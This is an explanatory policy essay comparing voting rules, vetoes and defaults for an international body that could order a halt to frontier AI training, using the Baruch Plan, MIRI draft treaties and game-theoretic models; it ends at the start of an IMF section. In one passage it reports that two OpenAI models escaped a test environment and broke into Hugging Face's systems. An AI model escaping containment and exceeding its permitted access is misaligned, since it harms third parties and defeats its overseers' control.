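# Voting rules, vetoes and appeals for an international decision to halt AI training

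## What a halt determination is and what its voting rule must settle

A halt determination is a formal finding by an international body that a treaty's trigger condition has been met. The finding obliges states to stop specified kinds of AI training. In proposals for such treaties, the usual trigger is that developers have come too close to loss of control, in which people can no longer control an AI system they have built. Researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen. No international body today has the power to make a halt determination.

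Under a conditional treaty of this kind, member states may keep training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, until a halt determination is made. Much of the argument is therefore about the determination itself and how many of those making it must agree.

Making the finding requires a technical body, either an expert staff or a network of government institutes, to test AI systems and report what they can do. It also requires someone to decide whether the results justify stopping work in which governments and companies have invested heavily. A treaty can leave that decision to the experts or give it to a council of member states that votes after hearing from them.

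### A treaty without a voting rule

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would leave the decision to experts. It reviews the treaty proposals published since 2023 and proposes its own "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty is based on a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could carry on as before below the threshold, but above it they would come under the oversight of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere (some have since changed their names). The institutes would set the threshold and revise it as training methods improve. They or other public bodies would test each large model during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

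The halt is the last step in this chain. If the institutes determine that a model poses unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use, the states in the treaty must ensure that its development pauses. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply this to both military and civilian models. Unlike some other proposals, theirs makes no exception for an international research laboratory. They think the treaty can work only if the United States and China both join.

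The proposal gives no rule for what happens when the institutes disagree. It listed seven at the time of writing, those of the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Suppose three of them judge a new American model too dangerous and the other four, including the American institute, do not. The developer must stop training if one institute's finding is enough, but may continue if the treaty requires a majority or all seven. The proposal also has no council between the institutes and the governments that must carry out the pause. If one finding were enough, the US government would therefore have to shut down an American company's project because of foreign testers' findings, even though its own experts disagreed.

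The review itself suggests that such disagreement is likely. The compute thresholds that different researchers have proposed for treaties range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. Testing is an immature science, and rewording a prompt can change the result considerably. Scholefield and colleagues also cite work by Marta Ziosi and others suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so the institutes would need to accept one another's results. In the example above, the American institute would hold the best evidence about the American model, and the other six would be voting partly on whether to trust it. When the paper came out in March 2025, China had no official national institute, only five institutions that together did similar work. The parties to a treaty that depends on China would first have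 to settle which of them counts as China's institute.

A second gap is what happens when the institutes are unsure. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that a pause follows if the institutes determine that it does. Testers can easily be neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to show that it is dangerous. This may even be the normal case. Britain's institute has said that tests cannot at present certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom the paper cites, points out that a worrying test score does not prove danger either, because a model that can answer hard questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon.

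Other researchers would resolve the doubt by placing the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do in many high-risk industries. Scholefield and colleagues go partway by letting the institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated number. Their example is the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A number would help, but someone must still judge whether the developer's evidence shows that risk is below it, and those judging may disagree. Other draft treaties do specify a voting rule, but they differ on whether a single power should be able to block a halt.

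### How the same votes can give different results

In a council of fifteen member states, eleven might want to halt a type of training and four might object. The council could count these votes in several ways.

Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects, so the halt fails. Consensus is slightly less strict than unanimity, because a state with doubts can stay silent and let the decision through. Under a qualified majority, a decision needs a fixed share of the votes, greater than half. If that share is two-thirds, the halt needs ten votes and passes with eleven.

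Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, according to population, financial contribution or some other measure, and the choice of weights can matter more than the choice of threshold. If the four objectors are large states that together hold 45 of 100 votes, the eleven supporters have only 55. That is well short of two-thirds, so the halt fails even though nearly three-quarters of the members support it.

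A veto is the power of one member to block a decision that would otherwise pass. The best-known example is in the United Nations Security Council, which has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a non-procedural decision needs at least nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member. (By long practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block the decision.) A proposal with eleven votes in favour and four against would therefore fail if any of the four came from a permanent member. Even a proposal with fourteen votes in favour would fail if the one vote against came from a permanent member.

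Under the Council's rule, a permanent member can stop the Council from acting but cannot make it act. This matters for a halt because a veto protects whatever remains in force when the Council does nothing.

### Starting, continuing and lifting a halt

A treaty needs to provide for three separate votes: one to start a halt, one to continue it if the treaty has states review it at intervals, and one to lift it. Setting a single threshold for all three does not settle the default, meaning what stays in force if the body fails to decide.

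Suppose a council of ten states needs seven votes for any decision, and seven vote to start a halt. Six months later, two of the seven have changed their minds, so five states want to keep the halt and five want to end it. If, under the treaty, a halt lasts until the council lifts it, training stays stopped, because lifting the halt takes seven votes. If a halt instead expires after six months unless the council renews it, training resumes, because renewal also takes seven. The default determines the outcome, since the states' opinions and the threshold are the same in both cases. Under the first rule, any four states can keep the halt in place by refusing to lift it, and under the second, any four can end it by refusing to renew it.

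The choice of threshold and default affects how often two errors occur. A missed danger is a failure to halt when the danger is real, and a needless halt is one ordered or kept in place when it is not. Votes to start a halt and votes to lift one can each produce either error. A council that lifts a halt too early has also missed a danger, and a council that cannot agree to lift a halt may prolong it long after engineers have fixed the problem. A higher threshold for starting a halt makes needless halts rarer and missed dangers more common, while a higher threshold for lifting one makes missed dangers rarer and needless halts more common.

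People weigh the errors very differently. Scholefield and colleagues start from some experts' warning that loss of control could end in human extinction, which would be irreversible. A needless halt could be reconsidered, but it would also have victims if the optimists about AI are right. One of them, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that view, a great many people would die for each year of a needless halt. A state may also fear that if it obeyed the halt, a rival would keep training in secret, and the state would lose its lead without reducing the danger.

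### Who would decide, in the politics of late 2026

Amodei's essay is part of a debate that grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. That pause was a kind of halt, but one company imposed it on itself.

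On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signers wrote that no company or country can easily slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and institutional means of controlling the speed of AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown now, or name a body that would order one, a condition that would trigger it or a rule for voting on it. Mowshowitz thinks this vagueness helped to gather signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company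 to the same rules at the same time.

Some signers went further in their own comments, which Mowshowitz collected. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI agreed with the company's stated position that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should settle the pace of progress. Those processes can settle it within a democracy, but countries would still need a way to combine an American view with a Chinese one. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with, together with the countries that would follow their lead. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, supported the statement but promised to resist "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates to proceed". This worry is about the vote to lift a halt, so a good rule for starting one would not address it.

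In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can verify its safety commitments and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify compliance. The evaluators would inspect and report, while companies and governments would set the pace. Amodei adds that pacing does not mean halting model training, so his plan does not include the power that a halt determination would carry.

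Amodei (2026) is firmer on this in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. He proposes legislation instead, including a speed limit on the use of AI to improve its successors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could be used to help build the next one, and Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. A fixed wait applies automatically, without a finding of danger or a vote, but it also ends on schedule whether or not the danger has passed.

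Critics of the first essay addressed who should hold authority. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to entrusting so much power to the head of a company that was winning the race. The Toda Peace Institute, in *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, wanted the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to rest with a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition, with the United Nations working alongside regional organisations and independent assessors. This proposal comes closest in the autumn debate to describing a body that could make a halt determination. The US government meanwhile took a voluntary approach. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

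The main event between governments was Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two countries to use their talks to explore a slowdown. They instead announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements from the White House and China's State Council quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither quoted statement mentions a slowdown or a body to decide on one. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according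 to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

If these talks grew into a body with the power to halt training, and the two countries remained its only members with one vote each, there would be little choice among voting rules. A majority would require both votes, so each country could veto starting a halt and, unless the treaty let halts expire, lifting one.

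## The case for majority voting with no veto

Supporters of majority voting think a veto would defeat the purpose of the treaty, because a country could use it to protect its own training from a halt. A state accused of dangerous training has more reason than anyone to deny the danger, so these supporters would let it vote on the finding but not block it. They also think a veto would make decisions too slow. A system might become dangerous within weeks while a single member kept the training going just by asking for more evidence. Even a state that accepted the evidence could withhold its consent until the others made a concession on trade or territory.

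Governments first fought over this in 1946, when the danger was the atomic bomb.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet veto

In June of that year Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for international control. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an authority that would own or manage all atomic work potentially dangerous to world security and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, states would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of existing ones. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for violations such as seizing one of the authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence.

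The UN Charter allowed the permanent members to veto punishment. Baruch was willing to leave the veto alone in other matters, but he said that on atomic energy there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

Baruch also argued that delay was dangerous. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. But once the authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," Baruch told the Commission. "To delay may be to die." By itself, this argument supports a deadline for decisions. But a permanent member can cast a veto quickly, so a deadline without majority voting might only bring a faster refusal.

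The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he wanted to ban the weapons first. States would outlaw their production and use, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. The veto, he said, "should be retained in any circumstances". Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that Baruch's speech was warmly received, but that delegates afterwards said privately that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

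The Commission nevertheless adopted a report containing the clause on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, reported for the New York Herald Tribune that Gromyko said agreement among the five great powers was the basis of the Security Council's work and that the clause contradicted the Charter. Gromyko dismissed as "light-minded" the suggestion that only a would-be violator could want a veto. Yet he accepted that the inspection and control bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases".

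The Soviet Union would therefore accept majority voting on routine control but not on punishment. A halt determination resembles both, because it is a finding about danger, like an inspector's report, and it takes something valuable from a state, like a penalty. Under a conditional treaty, that state may have obeyed every rule until the finding. Baruch's complaint about shielding those who break their promises would not apply to it, but his practical worry would, since an innocent state with a large investment in AI has much the same interest in denying the danger as a guilty one.

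The dispute went beyond the veto. In a cable home on the day of the vote, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), listed Gromyko's other main objections, which were that the report did not place the control system within that of the Security Council and that a ban on the weapons should have come first. The record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows that he argued the following February that the American proposals were one-sided and would secure one country's monopoly. He also complained that eight months had been lost because the United States would not agree to a ban until the others adopted its whole plan, so each side was blaming the other for the delay.

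When the Security Council voted on the plan on 22 June 1948, nine of its eleven members approved it, but the Soviet Union vetoed it and Ukraine also voted against. In its instructions to the American delegation, the US State Department (1948) had called a Soviet vote in favour "unlikely" and treated the debate as a chance to show the world who was refusing. By the time of the vote, the Commission had reported a deadlock and suggested suspending its work, as the French delegate recalled in the UN Security Council the following year.

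No atomic authority was ever created, so we cannot learn from the episode how well majority voting would have worked. It does show how hard the rule is to adopt, because the states that hold a veto must first agree to give it up. The plan might have failed even if it had kept the veto. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an online collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

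### Why not just exclude the accused state?

A narrower rule would also stop a state from blocking a finding against it. The council could take away that state's vote and require the other members to be unanimous. Article 27 of the UN Charter similarly requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, though not when it votes on sanctions or force.

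Under this rule, the accused state needs only one ally to block a decision. Had it applied in June 1948, the Soviet Union could not have voted, but Ukraine, then a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, could have blocked the plan alone. A halt on AI training may also cover a whole class of training, and so affect every state whose developers do that kind of work. Excluding all those states from the vote might leave the decision to states with no frontier AI of their own. Majority voting avoids both problems because every member can vote and no single member can block a decision.

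### From a missing rule to a simple majority

Not all draft AI treaties have addressed voting rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed to ban AI systems above 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹. A conference of the member states would review the limits at least once a year. The members would also promise to negotiate the creation of an agency, which would adjust the limits and could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely.

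The draft has no voting rule for the conference or the agency. States that meet without an agreed voting rule usually fall back on consensus, which would give every member a veto in practice. Under the draft, states would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and report suspected development of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council. Any permanent member could then veto action against itself, the arrangement Baruch had wanted to end.

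*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published in September 2025, omits that veto. It accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute switched to unanimity in a later proposal. The draft is stricter than a conditional treaty because it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations from the start. Member states would have to give a new International Superintelligence Agency advance notice of any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations on their territory.

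Even so, this agency would make decisions much like a halt determination. It could lower the limits, making some previously legal training illegal. It could also order a pause in one training run or a whole class of them if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour. The draft does not specify which part of the agency would give that order.

Article III of the draft sets up an Executive Council of 15 members to oversee the agency's technical staff. The five permanent members of the Security Council have guaranteed seats, and the full membership elects the other ten for two-year terms, spread fairly across the world's regions. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. The annotations cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a reason for the guaranteed seats, since it would probably have failed early without those five states. They cite the statute of the International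 Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as the source of the voting procedures.

Most decisions need only a simple majority, including approval of an emergency change to the limits. The Director-General, who heads the agency, can make such a change at once, but it lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Members first try to reach consensus. If they have not done so after 24 hours, they vote, and the change stands if a majority of those "present and voting" accept it. Baruch's case for speed rested on a warning time of about a year, while this draft allows one day for persuading a reluctant member.

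### Six votes out of fifteen

The council decides by a majority of those "present and voting", and it can act once ten of its 15 members (two-thirds) are present. A majority is eight if all 15 vote but six if only ten do, so two-fifths of the council could set a limit that binds every state in the treaty.

Abstentions could lower the number further. In UN practice, a member that abstains usually counts as present but not voting. If three of the ten abstained, only seven votes would count and four would be enough. The annotations describe the rule differently, as approval by "a simple majority of Executive Council members", which would mean eight votes however many members attended. Negotiators would need to choose between these readings, because the first could allow a halt with half as many votes as the second.

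Members can also block a halt by staying away. If six are absent, only nine remain and the council cannot vote. This is easier than voting a measure down, which would normally take eight members at a full meeting. So although the draft removes the veto of any single state, any six members can still block a decision together. The five permanent members would need a sixth to join their boycott, because the ten elected members would still make a quorum, and six of those ten could decide.

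Some decisions do require a two-thirds majority, including appointing or dismissing the Director-General. The council also needs two-thirds to grant exceptions for activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and the Director-General must consider the activity safe. This makes it harder to permit a large training run than to forbid one, which makes sense if one fears a missed danger more than a needless halt. However, the draft seems to let a simple majority raise the limit for everyone if the technical staff propose it, so allowing all large runs could take fewer votes than allowing one kind.

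The draft does let any party veto an amendment by rejecting it, and changing the voting procedures requires an amendment. A state that joined could therefore be sure that the others would not later change the voting rule over its objection, but it would have no such assurance about the limits themselves.

### The fear of a hostile majority

A state might still refuse to join because it expected to be outvoted. A majority that wanted to slow a rival could exaggerate a danger, or sincerely believe in one that suited its interests. States with no frontier developers would give up little by voting for a halt, and under the 2025 draft they could easily fill most of the ten elected seats.

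A state that lost such a vote could face severe consequences. Under the draft, the parties would presume that anyone training beyond the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, an AI capable of destroying humanity. The draft would let them respond by seizing AI hardware or destroying it by military force. A state could leave the treaty, but only after giving 12 months' notice and either giving up its large clusters of AI chips or making them unusable. A great power would know these terms before it signed, but whether it would submit to them is a separate question.

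Some features of the draft make abuse harder. The technical staff propose changes to the limits and the council accepts or rejects them, so a hostile majority would need the Director-General's cooperation. But a two-thirds majority could dismiss a Director-General who refused and appoint another. The limits also apply to every member, including those that vote for them, though this is a weaker safeguard when only one or two countries have developers near the limit. An order to pause a single training run could be aimed at one company.

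The usual reply to this fear is to require a two-thirds majority for a halt. At a full meeting of 15, a halt would then need ten votes instead of eight, and a state opposing it would need five allies to block it instead of seven. This protection is reliable only if the rule counts absent members too, so that a halt always needs ten votes. If the rule counts only members present and voting, the benefit almost disappears when many are absent. With ten members voting, two-thirds is seven votes, just one more than a simple majority of those ten and fewer than the eight needed for a simple majority of the whole council.

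Even a two-thirds rule would not protect a state with very few allies. Ten of the twelve members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan in 1946, and nine of the eleven members of the Security Council did in 1948. Both shares are above 80 per cent, so the Soviet Union would have lost under a two-thirds rule as well as a simple majority. It had no atomic bomb at the time, and it believed the plan would preserve the American lead.

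A two-thirds rule therefore protects a state well if it belongs to a bloc of six or more, but poorly if it might stand almost alone. The 2025 annotations mention starting with only the United States and China, partly because each would then give up the least autonomy, though each would also keep a veto.

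## The case for requiring every leading AI power to agree

Supporters of a veto start from the fact that nobody can force the United States or China to stop training AI. They expect a halt to fail if either country opposed it, whatever the council decided, and they expect neither to sign a treaty that lets other states order one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) switched to a veto rule of this kind in November 2025, two months after publishing a draft with a 15-member council.

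### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Every "proactive" decision would need consensus, and without it nothing would change. Each member could also veto decisions of the technical body, which would monitor training and propose changes to the limits. The council could invite other states to join its debates and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

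The November draft keeps the September draft's limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and mainly changes who decides. An emergency change to the limits still lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, but approval now requires both the United States and China instead of a majority of those voting. The two countries must also agree on the Director-General, whom two-thirds of the council could appoint or dismiss under the September draft. Much of the inspection work moves from an international agency to American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services, coordinated by the technical body.

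Scher and colleagues argue for a small council. They think the voting rule should reflect that no agreement can work without these two countries. They also expect an agreement to adapt faster when fewer governments have to approve each change. Finally, each power gives up less autonomy than it would to a central agency, because it keeps its own means of checking on the other.

The United States and China would still be deciding for everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before a third country caught up. They expect the two powers to attract nearly all other states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and to sanction some of the rest. The draft allows the council to grow but leaves its eventual membership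 to negotiation.

The 2026 versions keep this design. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May, describes a council made up "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. The council decides unanimously, and its members can veto the technical body. The conference version published in July under the original title (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) still centres on a coalition led by the two countries.

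### A veto over training and a veto over pauses

Under the November draft, a training run above 10²² operations cannot start without written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes, so each power can block such runs anywhere in the coalition, including in the other's data centres.

Once a run is under way, a veto can keep it going. The September draft did not specify who would order a pause. The November draft gives that power to the technical body, which also decides when training is safe to resume. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pause orders. As written, it would let the United States veto a pause in an American run, and China a pause in a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues support this reading in their commentary on the draft, where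 they write that the technical body's rapid decisions stand only if no council member vetoes them. The article on training also has no provision for an inspector to withdraw approval after a run has begun.

This gap would matter less under MIRI's low limits than under a conditional treaty. The draft estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 1,600 of them could finish the largest permitted run in a week, so most of the control comes from inspectors approving runs beforehand. Under a conditional treaty, frontier runs would be far larger and could last for months, so much more would depend on the power to interrupt them.

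The Director-General may be able to bypass the veto temporarily, because the draft provides that emergency changes to the limits "remain in effect for thirty days". If this is read as an exception to the general veto, the Director-General could make a training run illegal for a month by setting the limit below its size, even if the host country objected. After 30 days, that country could end the measure by withholding its approval.

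The veto could also prolong a pause. The technical body also decides when training may safely resume, so a rival could presumably veto that decision too. A government that had accepted a pause would then need its rival's consent to restart, unless it could still veto the original order, which the draft leaves open. A government that foresaw this might veto a pause it would otherwise have accepted for a few weeks.

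### Why unanimity might outlast majority rule

The strongest theoretical support for a veto comes from the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli. Most voting theory assumes that someone can enforce the result. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), Maggi and Morelli drop that assumption and ask which voting rules sovereign states would keep obeying. Their 2003 working paper, *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, contains the proofs.

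In their model, an organisation faces an endless series of decisions about whether to act together. Acting brings every member the same benefit, but only if all of them take part. The burden of acting is smaller than the benefit for some members and larger for others. No member knows which group it will be in next time.

In one of their examples, joint action brings each of two countries a benefit of 1 at a cost of either 0.5 or 1.2. When their costs differ, the low-cost country gains 0.5 from acting and the high-cost country loses 0.2. Since the gain is larger than the loss and each country will sometimes be on each side, both do best in the long run if they act whenever either one wants to.

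The trouble is that the reluctant country can save 0.2 by refusing. Maggi and Morelli assume that a refusal ends all future cooperation, so the country will comply only if that cooperation is worth more to it than the saving. Write B for the benefit, H for the high cost and U for the average value of the voting rule to each member per decision. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next decision relative to the present one. A reluctant member then complies if

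H − B ≤ δU / (1 − δ)

The left side is what a country saves by refusing, and the right side is the discounted value of all future cooperation. Suppose each country has an even chance of a low or high cost, independently of the other. If they act whenever either wants to, each gains 0.2 per decision, and the rule survives if δ is at least one half. Under unanimity they act only when both want to, so each gains only 0.125 per decision. But unanimity survives however little they care about the future, because no country has to act against its own interest.

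More generally, if governments care enough about future decisions, the best lasting rule is the one they would choose if enforcement were perfect, which is normally some kind of majority. Otherwise, it is unanimity. A threshold between the two does not help, because raising it from 60 to 80 per cent leaves an outvoted member just as tempted to refuse to comply and makes the organisation less valuable by blocking worthwhile decisions. A two-thirds rule for halts would therefore produce fewer outvoted states than a simple majority, but each would be at least as likely to defy the result.

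In the model, δ is low when governments are unstable or the organisation seldom makes decisions. Higher stakes also favour unanimity. If the high cost in the example rises from 1.2 to 1.4, refusing saves 0.4, and the reluctant country complies only if δ is at least 0.73. Maggi and Morelli show that, for some values of δ, the best lasting arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes questions and majority voting on routine ones. In 1946, Gromyko similarly accepted majority voting in the inspection bodies but insisted on a veto over punishment.

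A halt seems well suited to a unanimity rule because it would be rare and very costly, and no outside force could impose it on a great power.

### Where a halt treaty departs from the model

The assumption about enforcement fits the United States and China well but most other states poorly, because the two countries could punish those states with sanctions or cut off their supply of AI chips.

The assumption that members start out alike does not fit AI at all. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites estimates that Huawei will produce only 1–2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Most countries have no frontier developers and already know they would lose little from a halt. Maggi and Morelli suggest that, among unequal members, the best lasting rule might give a veto only to the powerful, who have least to lose if the organisation collapses.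 That would match a council in which only the leading AI powers have vetoes, but Maggi and Morelli offer the idea as an intuition and do not prove it.

The model's main comparison also requires at least three members, because it compares unanimity with a majority of more than half but not all of them. In a council of two, the only alternative to consensus is to let either power impose a halt on both, as in the two-country example. The model is therefore more useful for choosing between a 15-member majority and a great-power veto than for designing a council of two.

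A bigger difficulty is secret cheating. In the model, a member that votes to act also wants to carry out the decision, because the action fails for everyone if it stays out. But a state in an AI race could vote for a halt, let its rival stop and keep training in secret. If that gave it a decisive lead, the threat to end future cooperation would not deter it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem using Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. It concludes that such a pause will last only while each country would have enough time to respond if the other secretly moved ahead. A veto does not provide that time, which depends on how soon inspectors would notice and how fast a cheater could progress.

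Finally, a halt has to last. Two governments might agree to stop training, and a year later one of them might want to resume. If lifting the halt takes both votes, that government has the same reason to defect as an outvoted member. The self-enforcement argument therefore supports letting each power end a halt as well as block one. MIRI's draft does not go that far, since its ban stays in force until both powers agree to relax it or one completes the year-long process of leaving.

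### China and second place

A veto might also help persuade China to join. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

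Chinese reactions in September are consistent with their view. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the American debate "fear-mongering", and that calls for a slowdown had come across in China as an attempt to protect the American lead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cited Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. These statements are evidence of Beijing's public position, but its negotiators might accept more in private.

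A halt stops every country where it is, so a country that is behind has reason to fear being outvoted. If a majority could order a halt while American companies were six months ahead, China would have to stop six months behind. With a veto, China could refuse until it had caught up or won better terms.

However, the same rule could hold China back later. Under the November draft, the United States could refuse to raise the limits, and its inspectors could refuse to approve Chinese training runs. The draft narrows the gap mainly through its low limit on training. Scher and colleagues set it below the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so neither country could train another model on that scale. They accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. American companies could still run existing models on many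 more chips, though, so some of their advantage would remain.

China could also value a veto as a way to protect itself from rules that others might adopt after it joined. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted voting than where they decide unanimously. They argue that weaker states want a way out when others can outvote them. A veto offers similar protection without the need to leave. It would be especially useful under MIRI's agreement, which requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, because during that time the council and the technical body could act to ensure that the departing state could not pursue superintelligence.

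Still, a veto removes a reason to stay out without giving countries a reason to join. The United States and China could each refuse any proposal at their September summit, yet they reached no agreement to slow down. Prescott (2026) writes in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the meeting may be remembered as a fatal blunder.

### What the veto costs

Baruch's objection applies fully to a council of two, where a country accused of dangerous training holds half the votes. The same two governments would also arbitrate disputes under the agreement. If one vetoed a pause, the other could refuse to approve future runs or give notice of withdrawal. According to MIRI, the draft would also let the other government impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use targeted cyber or military force against a project to build superintelligence. Using force between nuclear powers would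 be far more dangerous than holding a vote.

Supporters of the veto can reply that majority voting would lead to the same confrontation, since a great power could ignore a finding as easily as veto it. But a state that ignores a binding finding breaks the treaty, which gives its opponents at home and its allies abroad grounds to object. They would not have those grounds if the state used a veto they had agreed to.

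A member can also withhold its consent to win concessions on other issues. China might privately accept that a type of training was dangerous but refuse to vote for a halt until the United States relaxed its export controls on chips. The training would continue in the meantime. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, analyse negotiations in which each player can declare that it will reject any offer below a certain level, and the declaration then binds the player with a fixed probability. They find that an inefficient outcome is always possible under unanimity. Efficient outcomes are also possible, but only if declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. This supports keeping the council small, though even two members may fail to reach a good bargain.

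Concessions can also help. Maggi and Morelli find that compensating outvoted members can sustain majority rule where it would otherwise break down, because those members are less tempted to disobey. The United States could, for example, offer China access to chips for permitted uses in return for obeying a halt. But a member that favours a halt may vote against it in the hope of being compensated. Compensation also fails if governments care too little about the future, in which case unanimity is still the best rule that can last.

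The objection from other states is harder to answer. An Indian or French company that wanted to train a model above 10²² operations would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors, even though its own government had no vote on the rules. Some governments without a vote have bargaining power. MIRI notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Under the November draft, Taiwan would be asked to accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear inspections. The council could offer the Netherlands a seat to secure its cooperation, but under the consensus rule the Dutch government could then veto halts in every other country.

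## The case for weighted votes and double majorities

A treaty can protect the leading AI powers without naming any of them as a veto holder. It can give them more votes than other states, or it can count votes in two ways and require a halt to win both counts. Supporters of such rules think the fear of a hostile majority is reasonable, but they also agree with Baruch that an accused state should not have a veto. They would tie each state's influence to what it contributes or stands to lose, so that only substantial opposition could block a halt. Several international bodies already vote this way, though few of them require states to stop an activity.

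### How the IMF gives one member a veto without naming it

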